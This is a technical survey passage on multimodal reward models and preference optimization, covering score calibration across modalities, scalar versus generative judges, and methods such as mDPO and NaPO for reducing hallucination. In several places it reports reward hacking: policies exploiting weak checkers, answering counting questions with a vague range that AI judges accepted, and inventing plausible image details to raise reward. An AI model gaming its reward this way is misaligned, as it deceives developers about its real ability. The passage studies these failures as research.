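Another option is to average the scores of several complete reward models. One model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored an average of 81.0% on multimodal benchmarks and 74.8% on text benchmarks. Another, built on InternVL3-8B, scored 78.1% on multimodal benchmarks and 81.1% on text. Combining the two gave 82.6% on multimodal benchmarks and 80.7% on text, and adding a text-only model raised the text result to 82.7%. Averaging combines the models' different strengths without a rule for choosing between them, but it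 requires running all of them.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a system that divides rewards by task. It lists 12 domains, including mathematics, charts, locating objects and operating a computer screen, and only video is defined by its modality. Dividing rewards this way makes sense because the same answer can be right in one task and wrong in another. In mathematics, "43" and "43.0" are equivalent, but a model transcribing the text in an image should preserve the difference. The transcription reward therefore depends on how many characters would have to change to correct the answer, while numerical answers about charts only have to be close enough. A text-based reward model also scores answers for fluency and following instructions, but it can't check them against the image.

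None of these systems has a separate head for each modality. Xiaomi's comes closest, but it has two models instead of two heads, and one of them handles both images and video. Separate heads for each modality therefore seem uncommon, though this is a small sample.

Separate rewards also don't prevent interference during reinforcement learning, because they all train the same policy. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a case where the checker for science and mathematics answers worked well, but the checkers for other single-image and multi-image questions didn't. The policy learned to exploit the weak checkers. After about 150 training steps, its science and mathematics reward stopped rising, and its benchmark scores in those subjects fell sharply. In other early experiments, a policy learned to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some AI judges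 accepted.

The interference Xiaomi describes is also between tasks rather than modalities. Reinforcement learning made the policy's answers longer on reasoning tasks and shorter on counting and locating objects. Training on all the tasks together made it hard to match the results of training on each one alone. After reinforcement learning, the model's score on Video-MMMU, a video question-answering test, fell from 53.1% to 43.3%, while its score for finding described events in videos rose from 38.5% to 50.0%. Both tests use video, so a separate video head would have covered both.

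### Scores with no common zero

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the last train leaves, and the assistant can reply in writing or speech. A text head scores the written reply and a speech head scores the spoken one. Developers trained each head only on pairs of replies in its own modality, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

Adding a constant to every score leaves that loss unchanged because the constant cancels in the subtraction. But a constant added to only one head's scores doesn't cancel when they are compared with another head's. If the text head gives the written reply 1.2 and the speech head gives the spoken reply 2.0, the spoken reply wins by 0.8. If we then add 3 to all the text head's scores, the written reply scores 4.2 and wins by 2.2. The text head fits its training data equally well either way, so the winner is arbitrary.

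The gaps between scores can also differ in size across modalities. The earlier calculation from agreement rates implies that an annotator picks the more popular response about 84% of the time for text and 71% for generated sound. To reproduce a probability *q*, a head must separate the two scores by ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is 1.66 for text and 0.90 for sound. A one-point gap therefore doesn't mean the same thing in each modality, and part of the difference reflects how consistent the annotators are.

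A common reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), seems to solve both problems. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. Adding the same constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages.

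This works only if one head scores the whole group. The table shows two written and two spoken replies to the question about the train. On the left, the text and speech heads happen to have the same zero point. On the right, the speech head's scores are all 3 points higher.

| Reply | Score, common zero | Advantage | Score, speech head shifted | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Written, wrong platform | 1.0 | −1.34 | 1.0 | −1.24 |
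| Written, correct | 2.0 | +0.45 | 2.0 | −0.69 |
| Spoken, mumbled | 1.5 | −0.45 | 4.5 | +0.69 |
| Spoken, clear | 2.5 | +1.34 | 5.5 | +1.24 |

After the shift, both spoken replies have positive advantages and both written replies have negative ones, so the policy learns to speak regardless of the reply's quality. Normalising the written and spoken replies separately would remove the shift, but also any real difference between them, so the policy could never learn when speech is the better choice.

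Xiaomi's system avoids the problem because it chooses the reward by the type of task, so the responses to one prompt, all of them text, go to the same reward model. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* also describes scaling every reward to between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make 0.6 from one model equivalent to 0.6 from another. Averaging several complete models is also not affected by arbitrary constants, because every model scores every response, although a model with widely spread scores will have more influence. But a developer who keeps every response above a fixed score, whichever head produced it, would favour the modality whose head happens to give higher scores.

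A shared head doesn't guarantee the same zero point for every modality either. If no training pair compares a written reply with a spoken one, the head could add 3 points to every spoken reply without increasing its loss. None of the training sets compared earlier has such pairs, because both responses in a pair always have the same modality. Sharing weights may still keep scores roughly comparable across modalities.

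The most direct remedy is to include pairs that compare a written reply with a spoken one, so that annotators' choices determine how the two modalities rank. Another is to train on an absolute target. The experts in the robot model by Chen and colleagues all predict the share of the task that remains, on a scale from −1 at the start to 0 at the end, so their outputs mean the same thing. Few tasks have such a natural scale, but ratings of individual responses could serve the same purpose if annotators rated consistently across modalities.

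Zhang and colleagues tested a penalty that pulls scores towards zero:

penalty = λ × (score of chosen + score of rejected)²

Accuracy generally fell as the penalty's weight, λ, rose from 0 to 0.1. Even if accuracy hadn't fallen, the penalty wouldn't make scores comparable, because it moves the midpoint of every pair's scores towards zero, whether both replies are excellent or both are terrible. A score of zero therefore wouldn't correspond to any particular level of quality.

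### Scalar scores or written verdicts?

A generative reward model that accepts both text and audio could compare the written and spoken replies directly, so it wouldn't need two scores with a common zero. It could still be biased towards one modality, as GPT-5 was towards puzzle solutions that contained images. It's less clear whether it would judge as accurately as a scalar model.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same 200,000 pairs, mostly about images. They also included the hybrid that writes a critique and then scores it with a head. The last column averages accuracy over three categories.

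| Reward model | Safety and bias | Coding | Mathematics | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scalar | 42.9% | 49.3% | 78.5% | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| Critique, then score | 78.5% | 52.3% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Generative, no training | 77.6% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| Generative, verdict only | 75.3% | 55.5% | 76.1% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| Generative, with reasons | 95.7% | 57.4% | 74.9% | 68.3% | 64.1% |
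| Generative, with reasons and reinforcement learning | 99.6% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 76.8% | 71.4% |

The best generative model leads the scalar model by 57 points on safety and bias, mainly because of the training data. Scalar models trained on other datasets reached 95% to 98% on the same questions (see the previous section). This scalar model scored 42.9%, which is below chance, so it must have learned a preference that often favors the wrong answer. The untrained generative model already scored 77.6%, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that generative models keep more of what they knew before preference training.

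The lead on coding is harder to explain with data, because no single dataset that Zhang and colleagues tried brought a scalar model much above chance. Writing out the reasons isn't enough by itself, since accuracy was only 57.4% before reinforcement learning.

The scalar model did better overall on VL-RewardBench because it scored 79.8% on general questions, compared with 64.8% for the best generative model. The generative model was more accurate on hallucination questions, at 85.7% against 78.4%. A generative model trained to output only its verdict came within 3 points of the scalar model on both benchmarks. The form of the output therefore seems to matter less than the written reasoning and the reinforcement learning.

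*R1-Reward* (2025), which introduced the generative model in the table's last row, reports the opposite result on VL-RewardBench. Its generative model had an overall accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 56.4% for a scalar model trained on the same pairs. The best scalar model in Zhang and colleagues' tests of different heads reached 76.5%. The 20-point difference between the two scalar models is larger than the difference between the scalar and generative models in either paper, so details such as the head and the training settings can easily decide which kind appears better.

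### One rubric for every modality

Kong and colleagues designed Omni-RRM as an alternative to separate reward models. It judges every modality by the same five criteria, including accuracy and safety, that the teacher models used to label its training data. The evidence for each criterion depends on the input. For accuracy, the model should check whether an answer mentions objects that appear in the image, puts a video's events in the right order, or describes sounds that are in the recording. It compares two answers in writing on each criterion, gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 10, and names the better one.

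Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the teachers' written judgments. It then writes several judgments of each pair, and GRPO favours the ones with higher rewards. Each part of the reward ranges from −1 to 1:

reward = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.2 × format

The preference part depends mostly on whether the model chooses the right answer, and partly on whether it matches the teachers' scores. The format part checks that the output has the required fields. The rubric part checks that the model has written something under all five criteria and that its comparisons support its verdict.

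These checks don't establish whether the model's reasons are true. Suppose the teachers score two answers 8 and 5, and the model scores them 5 and 8. If the model follows the format and argues consistently for the wrong answer, the preference part of its reward is −0.44, but its total reward is still 0.28. A perfect judgment gets 1.0, so training still favours the right verdict. But the model can get as much reward for supporting that verdict with a sound it invented as for basing it on the recording.

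Kong and colleagues measured the effect of the rubric by training a second model, Omni-RM, in the same two stages but without written justifications. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Test | Base model | Omni-RM, no justifications | Omni-RRM, imitation only | Omni-RRM, both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Images, VL-RewardBench (reasoning) | 57.8% | 64.0% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
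| Images, Multimodal RewardBench (preference) | 57.5% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 72.9% |
| Video | 66.3% | 68.7% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Audio | 62.4% | 64.3% | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| Average | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 71.8% |

The rubric raised average accuracy by 7.4 points, but the gain was 11.5 points on video and only 2.5 on audio. The audio gain may be small partly because the audio test mostly requires judging text. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement, since imitation alone left the model slightly behind Omni-RM.

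Omni-RM writes no reasons, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of these five criteria from the effect of written reasoning itself. UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that writes reasons without a fixed rubric, scored 66.6% and 71.4% on the two image tests and 77.8% on video, within 3 points of Omni-RRM on each. It was trained on different data, but its results suggest that the rubric adds little accuracy beyond free-form reasoning.

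The rubric may still make mistakes easier to find. If a judge prefers the wrong description of a recording, a developer can check whether the error appears under accuracy or fluency, which a scalar score doesn't show. In the human check of the training data described earlier, at least three of the four annotators accepted the teachers' written reasons in 79% of cases. The annotators didn't assess the reasons Omni-RRM writes, and written reasons may not reflect what determined the verdict.

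A shared rubric doesn't fully make scores comparable across modalities either. Kong and colleagues say their model gives relative preferences, not calibrated absolute scores, and they tested only whether it picks the better of two answers. An 8 for a caption and an 8 for an answer about a recording may therefore represent different levels of quality.

Written judgments are also slow. Omni-RRM took 3.6 seconds and an average of 265 tokens to compare two answers about an image on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. UnifiedReward-Think took 2.3 seconds and produced a slightly larger improvement in Best-of-N selection on images, 1.2 points against 1.0. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 judgments, or about 100 seconds at Omni-RRM's speed. A scalar model scores each of the eight once without writing any text, and extra heads on a shared backbone would add very little time.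 Separate reward models need more memory because each has its own backbone. Speed is a strong reason to use a scalar model in reinforcement learning, which scores huge numbers of responses. A written judge could label training pairs for the scalar model in advance, including pairs that compare speech with text, but the scalar model would then learn the judge's biases.

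## How does a neglected modality affect the model being trained?

If a reward model makes too little use of an image or recording, a policy can raise its reward by inventing plausible details. DPO, which has no separate reward model, has a related weakness because the policy can fit the preference pairs without changing how it uses the image. Newer versions of DPO reduce hallucinations considerably, although some of the improvement may come from more cautious answers rather than better use of the image. The results for audio are harder to interpret.

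### When invented details pay

Suppose a reward model adds *a* to a caption's score for each extra detail and subtracts *b* if the detail is false. If a detail has a probability *p* of being true, including it changes the expected reward by:

*a* − *b*(1 − *p*)

Including the detail raises the expected reward if *p* is greater than 1 − *a*/*b*. With an *a* of 0.5 and a *b* of 2, a detail must be more than 75% likely to be true to raise the expected reward, so the policy benefits from checking the photo. If the reward model underuses the photo and *b* is only 0.6, the threshold falls to 17%. If one park photo in five contains a dog, the policy can then increase its average reward by mentioning a dog in every caption of a park photo. When *b* is smaller than *a*, even a detail that is certainly false raises the expected reward.

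The reward model can therefore cause harm even if it only partly ignores the photo. If it ignores the photo completely, the highest-scoring caption for a given question is the same for every photo, and only the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy keeps the policy's captions tied to each photo's contents.

The most direct test would be to train one policy with a reward model that neglects images and another with one that uses them. Li and colleagues came close with their Best-of-64 experiments, in which ordinary reward models sometimes chose worse answers than those produced without selection, but they didn't train a policy on the scores.

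### What DPO's loss leaves out

DPO calculates a reward from the policy's own probabilities. For a response *y* to a question *q* about an image *m*, this implicit reward is:

*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*) = β ln [π(*y* | *m*, *q*) / π_ref(*y* | *m*, *q*)]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how far the policy can move from that copy. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With *y*_w as the chosen response and *y*_l as the rejected one, the loss is:

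loss = −ln σ(*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*_w) − *r*(*m*, *q*, *y*_l))

The function σ(*d*) is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), so this is the Bradley-Terry loss with implicit rewards in place of scores.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the plain park caption by 5 and lowers that of the caption with the dog by 10. The rewards are 0.5 and −1.0, the difference is 1.5, and the loss is about 0.20. The loss on this pair would be the same if the policy made those two changes for every photo, including one in which a dog is lying at the woman's feet. Both captions share the photo, so the policy can fit the pair just by making sentences about dogs less likely.

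The policy can still use the photo, because its starting probabilities already depend on it, and it may keep most of that ability. But it learns nothing new about using the photo from the preference pair, and a change that applies regardless of the photo can outweigh the ability it had. For example, lowering the log-probability of the caption with the dog by 10 makes that caption about 22,000 times less likely than under the frozen copy, even when the caption is true.

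### Preferring the right image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The result is suggestive, but DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the images could explain.

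Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. The first compares the same answer under two images:

image loss = −ln σ(*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*_w) − *r*(*m*′, *q*, *y*_w))

The corrupted image, *m*′, is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. If training changes the answer's log-probability by the same amount for every image, the two rewards cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. The policy can lower the loss only by making the answer depend more on which image it receives.

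The second term, called an anchor, encourages the chosen answer's reward to stay positive:

anchor loss = −ln σ(*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*_w) − δ)

Ordinary DPO can make the chosen answer less likely as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls further. For example, rewards of −0.5 for the chosen answer and −2.0 for the rejected one have the same difference of 1.5 as before. The anchor loss discourages this without ruling it out. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0, so the anchor loss is 0.97 when the chosen answer's reward is −0.5 and 0.47 when it is 0.5. The total mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO, image and anchor losses.

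In the table below, Object HalBench and AMBER test descriptions of images. Coverage is the share of an image's labelled objects that the description mentions.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, responses with an absent object | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
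| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Removing the image loss lowered Bunny's MMHalBench score from 2.96 to 2.36, a larger drop than removing the anchor, which lowered it to 2.50. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead of a crop as the corrupted image, the share of Bunny's Object HalBench responses that mentioned an absent object rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. An unrelated image is probably too easy to recognise as wrong. Crops may have a milder version of the same problem, since a policy could lower the image loss by becoming less confident whenever much of a scene is missing, without learning to check whether a particular object is there.

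### Changing the rejected answers

Another approach is to make the rejected answers show what happens when a policy relies on language alone. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, do this by attacking the image. They first select chosen answers that depend strongly on their images, using a measure they call image information gain:

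gain = ln π(*y* | *m*, *q*) − ln π(*y* | blank image, *q*)

An answer with a log-probability of −20 with the photo and −32 with a blank image has a gain of 12. The photo's pixels are then altered in 20 small steps, each designed to make the chosen answer less likely. The model's answer to the same question about the altered photo becomes the rejected answer. In one example, the question was which historical landmarks were visible. Qwen2-VL named the Colosseum and the Pantheon when given the altered image, but mentioned only a castle when random noise was used instead. The first answer is a better negative example because it is specific, fluent and wrong.

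The method, MBPO, combines 10,000 of these pairs with about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions. For each question, the policy generates 16 answers and gets a reward of 2 for each correct one and 0 for the rest. MBPO trains the policy on both kinds of data with a variant of GRPO. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training data | Object HalBench, responses with an absent object | MMHalBench score | MM-Vet score |
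|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.1% | 3.68 | 62.2 |
| Pairs made with random noise | 12.4% | 3.57 | 61.5 |
| Pairs made with adversarial images | 7.5% | 3.56 | 61.3 |
| Questions with known answers | 9.1% | 3.83 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial pairs and questions (MBPO) | 6.4% | 3.75 | 64.4 |

Adversarial pairs reduced invented objects far more than random noise did, but they slightly lowered the other two scores when used alone. The questions with known answers reduced invented objects almost as much and improved both other scores, without any special treatment of the image. Their reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so fluent prose alone doesn't raise it, although a policy can still guess some answers from the question alone.

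Each MBPO pair still compares two answers under the same original image, so a policy could in principle learn to fit the pairs from wording alone. Liu and colleagues found that the information gain of the chosen answers rose during training, which is some evidence against this. But they measured the gain on the training data, and a policy can also raise it by making those answers less likely when the image is blank.

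Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, create rejected answers by hiding one input completely. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers once with the image masked and once with the question masked. The first answer tends to follow common knowledge, and the second tends to describe irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers add both answers to an existing preference dataset, RLAIF-V, and call the result RLAIF-V-Bias.

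Some of these rejected answers are correct by luck. Asked about a bear's colour without the photo, a model may say brown, which is wrong for a polar bear but right for a brown one. Noise-aware preference optimization, or NaPO, reduces the effect of such mistakes by replacing −ln *P* with:

loss = (1 − *P*^*k*) / *k*

Here *P* is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the labelled preference, and *k* (*q* in the original formula) is between 0 and 1. As *k* approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss. The magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference between the two rewards is proportional to *P*^*k*(1 − *P*). When *P* is 0.1, this is 0.90 for *k* close to 0, 0.28 for *k* = 0.5, and 0.09 for *k* = 1. A larger *k* therefore limits the influence of pairs that contradict what the policy has learned.

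Such pairs may be mislabelled, but they may also be pairs where the image corrects a misleading habit. Li and colleagues try to separate these cases by using a text-only model in their reweighting method. NaPO instead sets *k* according to the average gap between chosen and rejected answers in each training batch, on the assumption, based on 100 hand-checked examples, that small gaps indicate more noise.

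### Fewer hallucinations or more caution?

A policy can hallucinate less by using the image better or by leaving out uncertain claims. Bunny seems to have left out some claims after training with mDPO, because its coverage of objects fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. But making fewer claims can't explain the whole improvement. If every claim had the same independent chance of being false, making 11% fewer claims would have reduced the share of responses with a hallucination from 64.9% to about 61%, but the share fell to 37.7%. The policy must have become more accurate or left out the claims most likely to be false.

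The MMHalBench results are similarly ambiguous. About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on Bunny came from questions with false premises, such as a question about a dog's collar when the image has no dog. The average score on these questions was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. A policy needs the image to identify which premises are false, but one that had learned to challenge the premise of every question would also improve on this category. Asking the same questions about images in which the premises are true would distinguish the two policies. On questions about an object's attributes, Bunny's score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.08 with mDPO, though each category seems to have only about 12 questions.

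Zhang, Tang and colleagues provide a more useful comparison by also testing models on VLind-Bench, which measures how much a model relies on common knowledge and language patterns instead of the image. Higher scores on its two measures mean less of this bias. DPO and mDPO used the original RLAIF-V pairs, while NaPO used the extended dataset.

| Model and training | VLind-Bench, commonsense bias | VLind-Bench, language prior | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage |
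|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 39.4 | 25.4 | 23.4% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 0.3 | 0.4 | 22.4% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, NaPO | 58.9 | 44.0 | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.5 | 20.9 | 37.6% | 50.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 37.1 | 21.2 | 19.9% | 50.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mDPO | 32.8 | 16.9 | 18.1% | 52.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, NaPO | 42.1 | 25.1 | 19.0% | 55.7% |

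With mDPO and NaPO, coverage rose slightly while hallucinations fell by 38% to 52%, so these policies weren't reducing hallucinations just by saying less. On the 13-billion-parameter model, however, mDPO halved the share of AMBER responses with hallucinations, but its language-prior score worsened from 20.9 to 16.9. A policy can evidently get better at describing ordinary scenes and still rely on language priors when an image contradicts them.

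The 7-billion-parameter results look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. A score of exactly zero on both measures suggests that the untrained model fails uniformly, such as by always giving the same answer, and a change in that behavior could raise the scores sharply. NaPO's lead over DPO is about 19 points on the smaller model but only 4 to 5 on the larger one, which also had less training.

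The added data and the new loss both contributed to NaPO's results. On the smaller model, ordinary DPO with the extended dataset scored 43.4 for commonsense bias and 32.2 for language prior, which falls between the scores of DPO on the original data and those of NaPO. Extra training examples don't explain all of the gain, because a version that used only one of the three types of rejected answer in each batch, to match the original amount of data, still scored 51.3 and 40.9.

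### Does the same remedy work for sound?

*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) applies mDPO to Qwen2-Audio, replacing the cropped image with a recording that has been silenced, reversed, partly masked or mixed with noise. Accuracy on audio questions from the DCASE 2025 challenge rose from 56.0% to 70.0%. On AH Existence, which asks whether a particular sound occurs in a recording, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 83.0%.

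Most of the gain doesn't seem to come from contrasting the recordings. On the DCASE validation questions, full mDPO scored 71.4%. Removing the audio contrast lowered this to 68.9%, while removing the anchor lowered it to 64.0%. The anchor makes the correct answer more likely, much as ordinary training on correct answers would. The model also trained on data from the benchmarks used to test it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice at the task, but Cosgrove and colleagues don't compare their method with ordinary DPO or fine-tuning, which would help check this.

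Accuracy also improved least on the questions that depend most on close listening, which ask about the timing and order of sounds. It rose from 39.2% to 43.8% on these questions and from 62.3% to 80.0% on the others. Two teams in the challenge scored above 60% on the timing questions, so much larger gains were possible.

When a model also processes video, the picture often causes it to neglect sound. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) reports that omni-modal models mostly favour vision and neglect audio. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) found that giving a model more video frames lowered its accuracy on questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%. For example, a model can report a siren when the video shows a silent police car.

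Ordinary DPO may not correct this, because police cars and sirens occur together in most videos. A policy can learn to describe the siren from the picture alone. *OmniDPO* (2025) adds separate losses for the two inputs:

loss = DPO loss + λ_V × visual loss + λ_A × audio loss

Each added loss trains the model to favour the chosen answer more when the input is complete than when the picture or sound is degraded. Developers can use the weights λ_V and λ_A to emphasise the neglected modality more. Baid and colleagues object that a siren with added noise still matches the police car in the picture, so the pair doesn't force the model to choose between picture and sound.

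They instead replace the soundtrack with one from another clip and train on two kinds of pair. In one, the prompt asks what can be heard, the chosen answer describes the new soundtrack, and the rejected answer describes the picture. In the other, one description is chosen when paired with the original soundtrack and rejected when paired with the new one. They train only the audio projector, which protects the model's visual abilities. They report fewer hallucinated sounds in three models.

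In the first kind of pair, the chosen answer always describes sounds and the rejected one always describes sights, so a policy could still learn the shortcut of using words about sound whenever the prompt mentions hearing. A description of the wrong soundtrack would be a harder rejected answer. The second kind is more demanding because the wording is identical, but a policy could fit it by detecting that the picture and soundtrack don't match.

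Preference training can also neglect a modality in the output. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a model whose replies alternate between text and audio tokens. Applying DPO to all the tokens made the speech match the text less closely, so the developers removed the audio tokens from the loss. This preserves the model's ability to speak, but the preference pairs then give no direct signal about how the speech should sound.

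### What reward models have delivered

Zhang and colleagues tested their scalar reward model, BaseReward, by using it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. They compared it with R1-Reward, a generative reward model, and with a rule that gives 1 if the answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A hybrid of the rule and BaseReward gives 1 for a match and otherwise gives BaseReward's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

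| Reward | Hallucination | V* (visual search) | MathVista (mathematics) | LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | WildVision (win rate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 43.1 | 74.9 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Rule | 46.3 | 74.8 | 63.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 74.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.4 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Rule and BaseReward | 47.5 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

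BaseReward alone helped most with conversation and slightly lowered the mathematics score. The rule improved mathematics but made conversation worse. These results are consistent with a reward model that is better at judging how an answer reads than whether it is right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the role of the image. Testing BaseReward without images, or training a policy with a text-only version, would do that.

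The policy trained with the hybrid reward did better than the untrained policy on every test. A policy could still exploit this reward somewhat, because a wrong answer that BaseReward scores at 3 receives 0.95, almost as much as a correct one. Subtracting a fixed amount from the rewards of wrong answers would widen the gap between wrong and correct answers while keeping the wrong answers in the same order.

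The benefit can be modest when a reward model only selects answers. Omni-RRM beat a majority vote by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and LLaVA-Critic, another judge, beat it by only 0.1 points on images. Omni-RRM's largest gain was on AVQA, which Kong and colleagues label as an audio benchmark. AVQA uses videos with sound, so the gain could come partly from better judgment of the picture. These results also don't show whether a policy trained on Omni-RRM's verdicts would improve.

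Ji and colleagues use the written critiques in Align-anything-200k to create better training pairs. They train a feedback model to write critiques, and the policy uses each critique to revise its own answer. The revised and original answers form a preference pair, which is used either for DPO or to train a reward model for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. The table shows the change from each model's initial score, with and without the critiques. The changes are comparable only within a row because the benchmarks use different scales.

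| Task | Initial score | DPO | DPO with critiques | PPO | PPO with critiques |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers about images (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| Answers about images (LLaVA-1.5-13B) | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| Answers about video (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Answers about sound (Qwen2-Audio-7B) | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

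Critiques improved the results in every row, but the gains on sound were very small. DPO with critiques raised the audio score by 1.5%, compared with 8% for the smaller image model and 9% for video. With PPO, the video gain was also small, about 1%, and training without critiques lowered the audio score. Ji and colleagues report that critiques made the average improvement 5.83 times as large, but this ratio is inflated where training without critiques achieved almost nothing. On video, for instance, DPO's gain was 14 times as large with critiques because it was only 0.02 without them.

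Poor critiques don't seem to explain the weak audio result. On held-out prompts, answers revised with the feedback model beat the initial model's answers 64.5% of the time for sound and 57.8% of the time for images. Yet training on these apparently useful revisions barely changed the audio benchmark score. The benchmark may not measure what the critiques improved, or the policy may have learned to write better answers without getting better at understanding audio.
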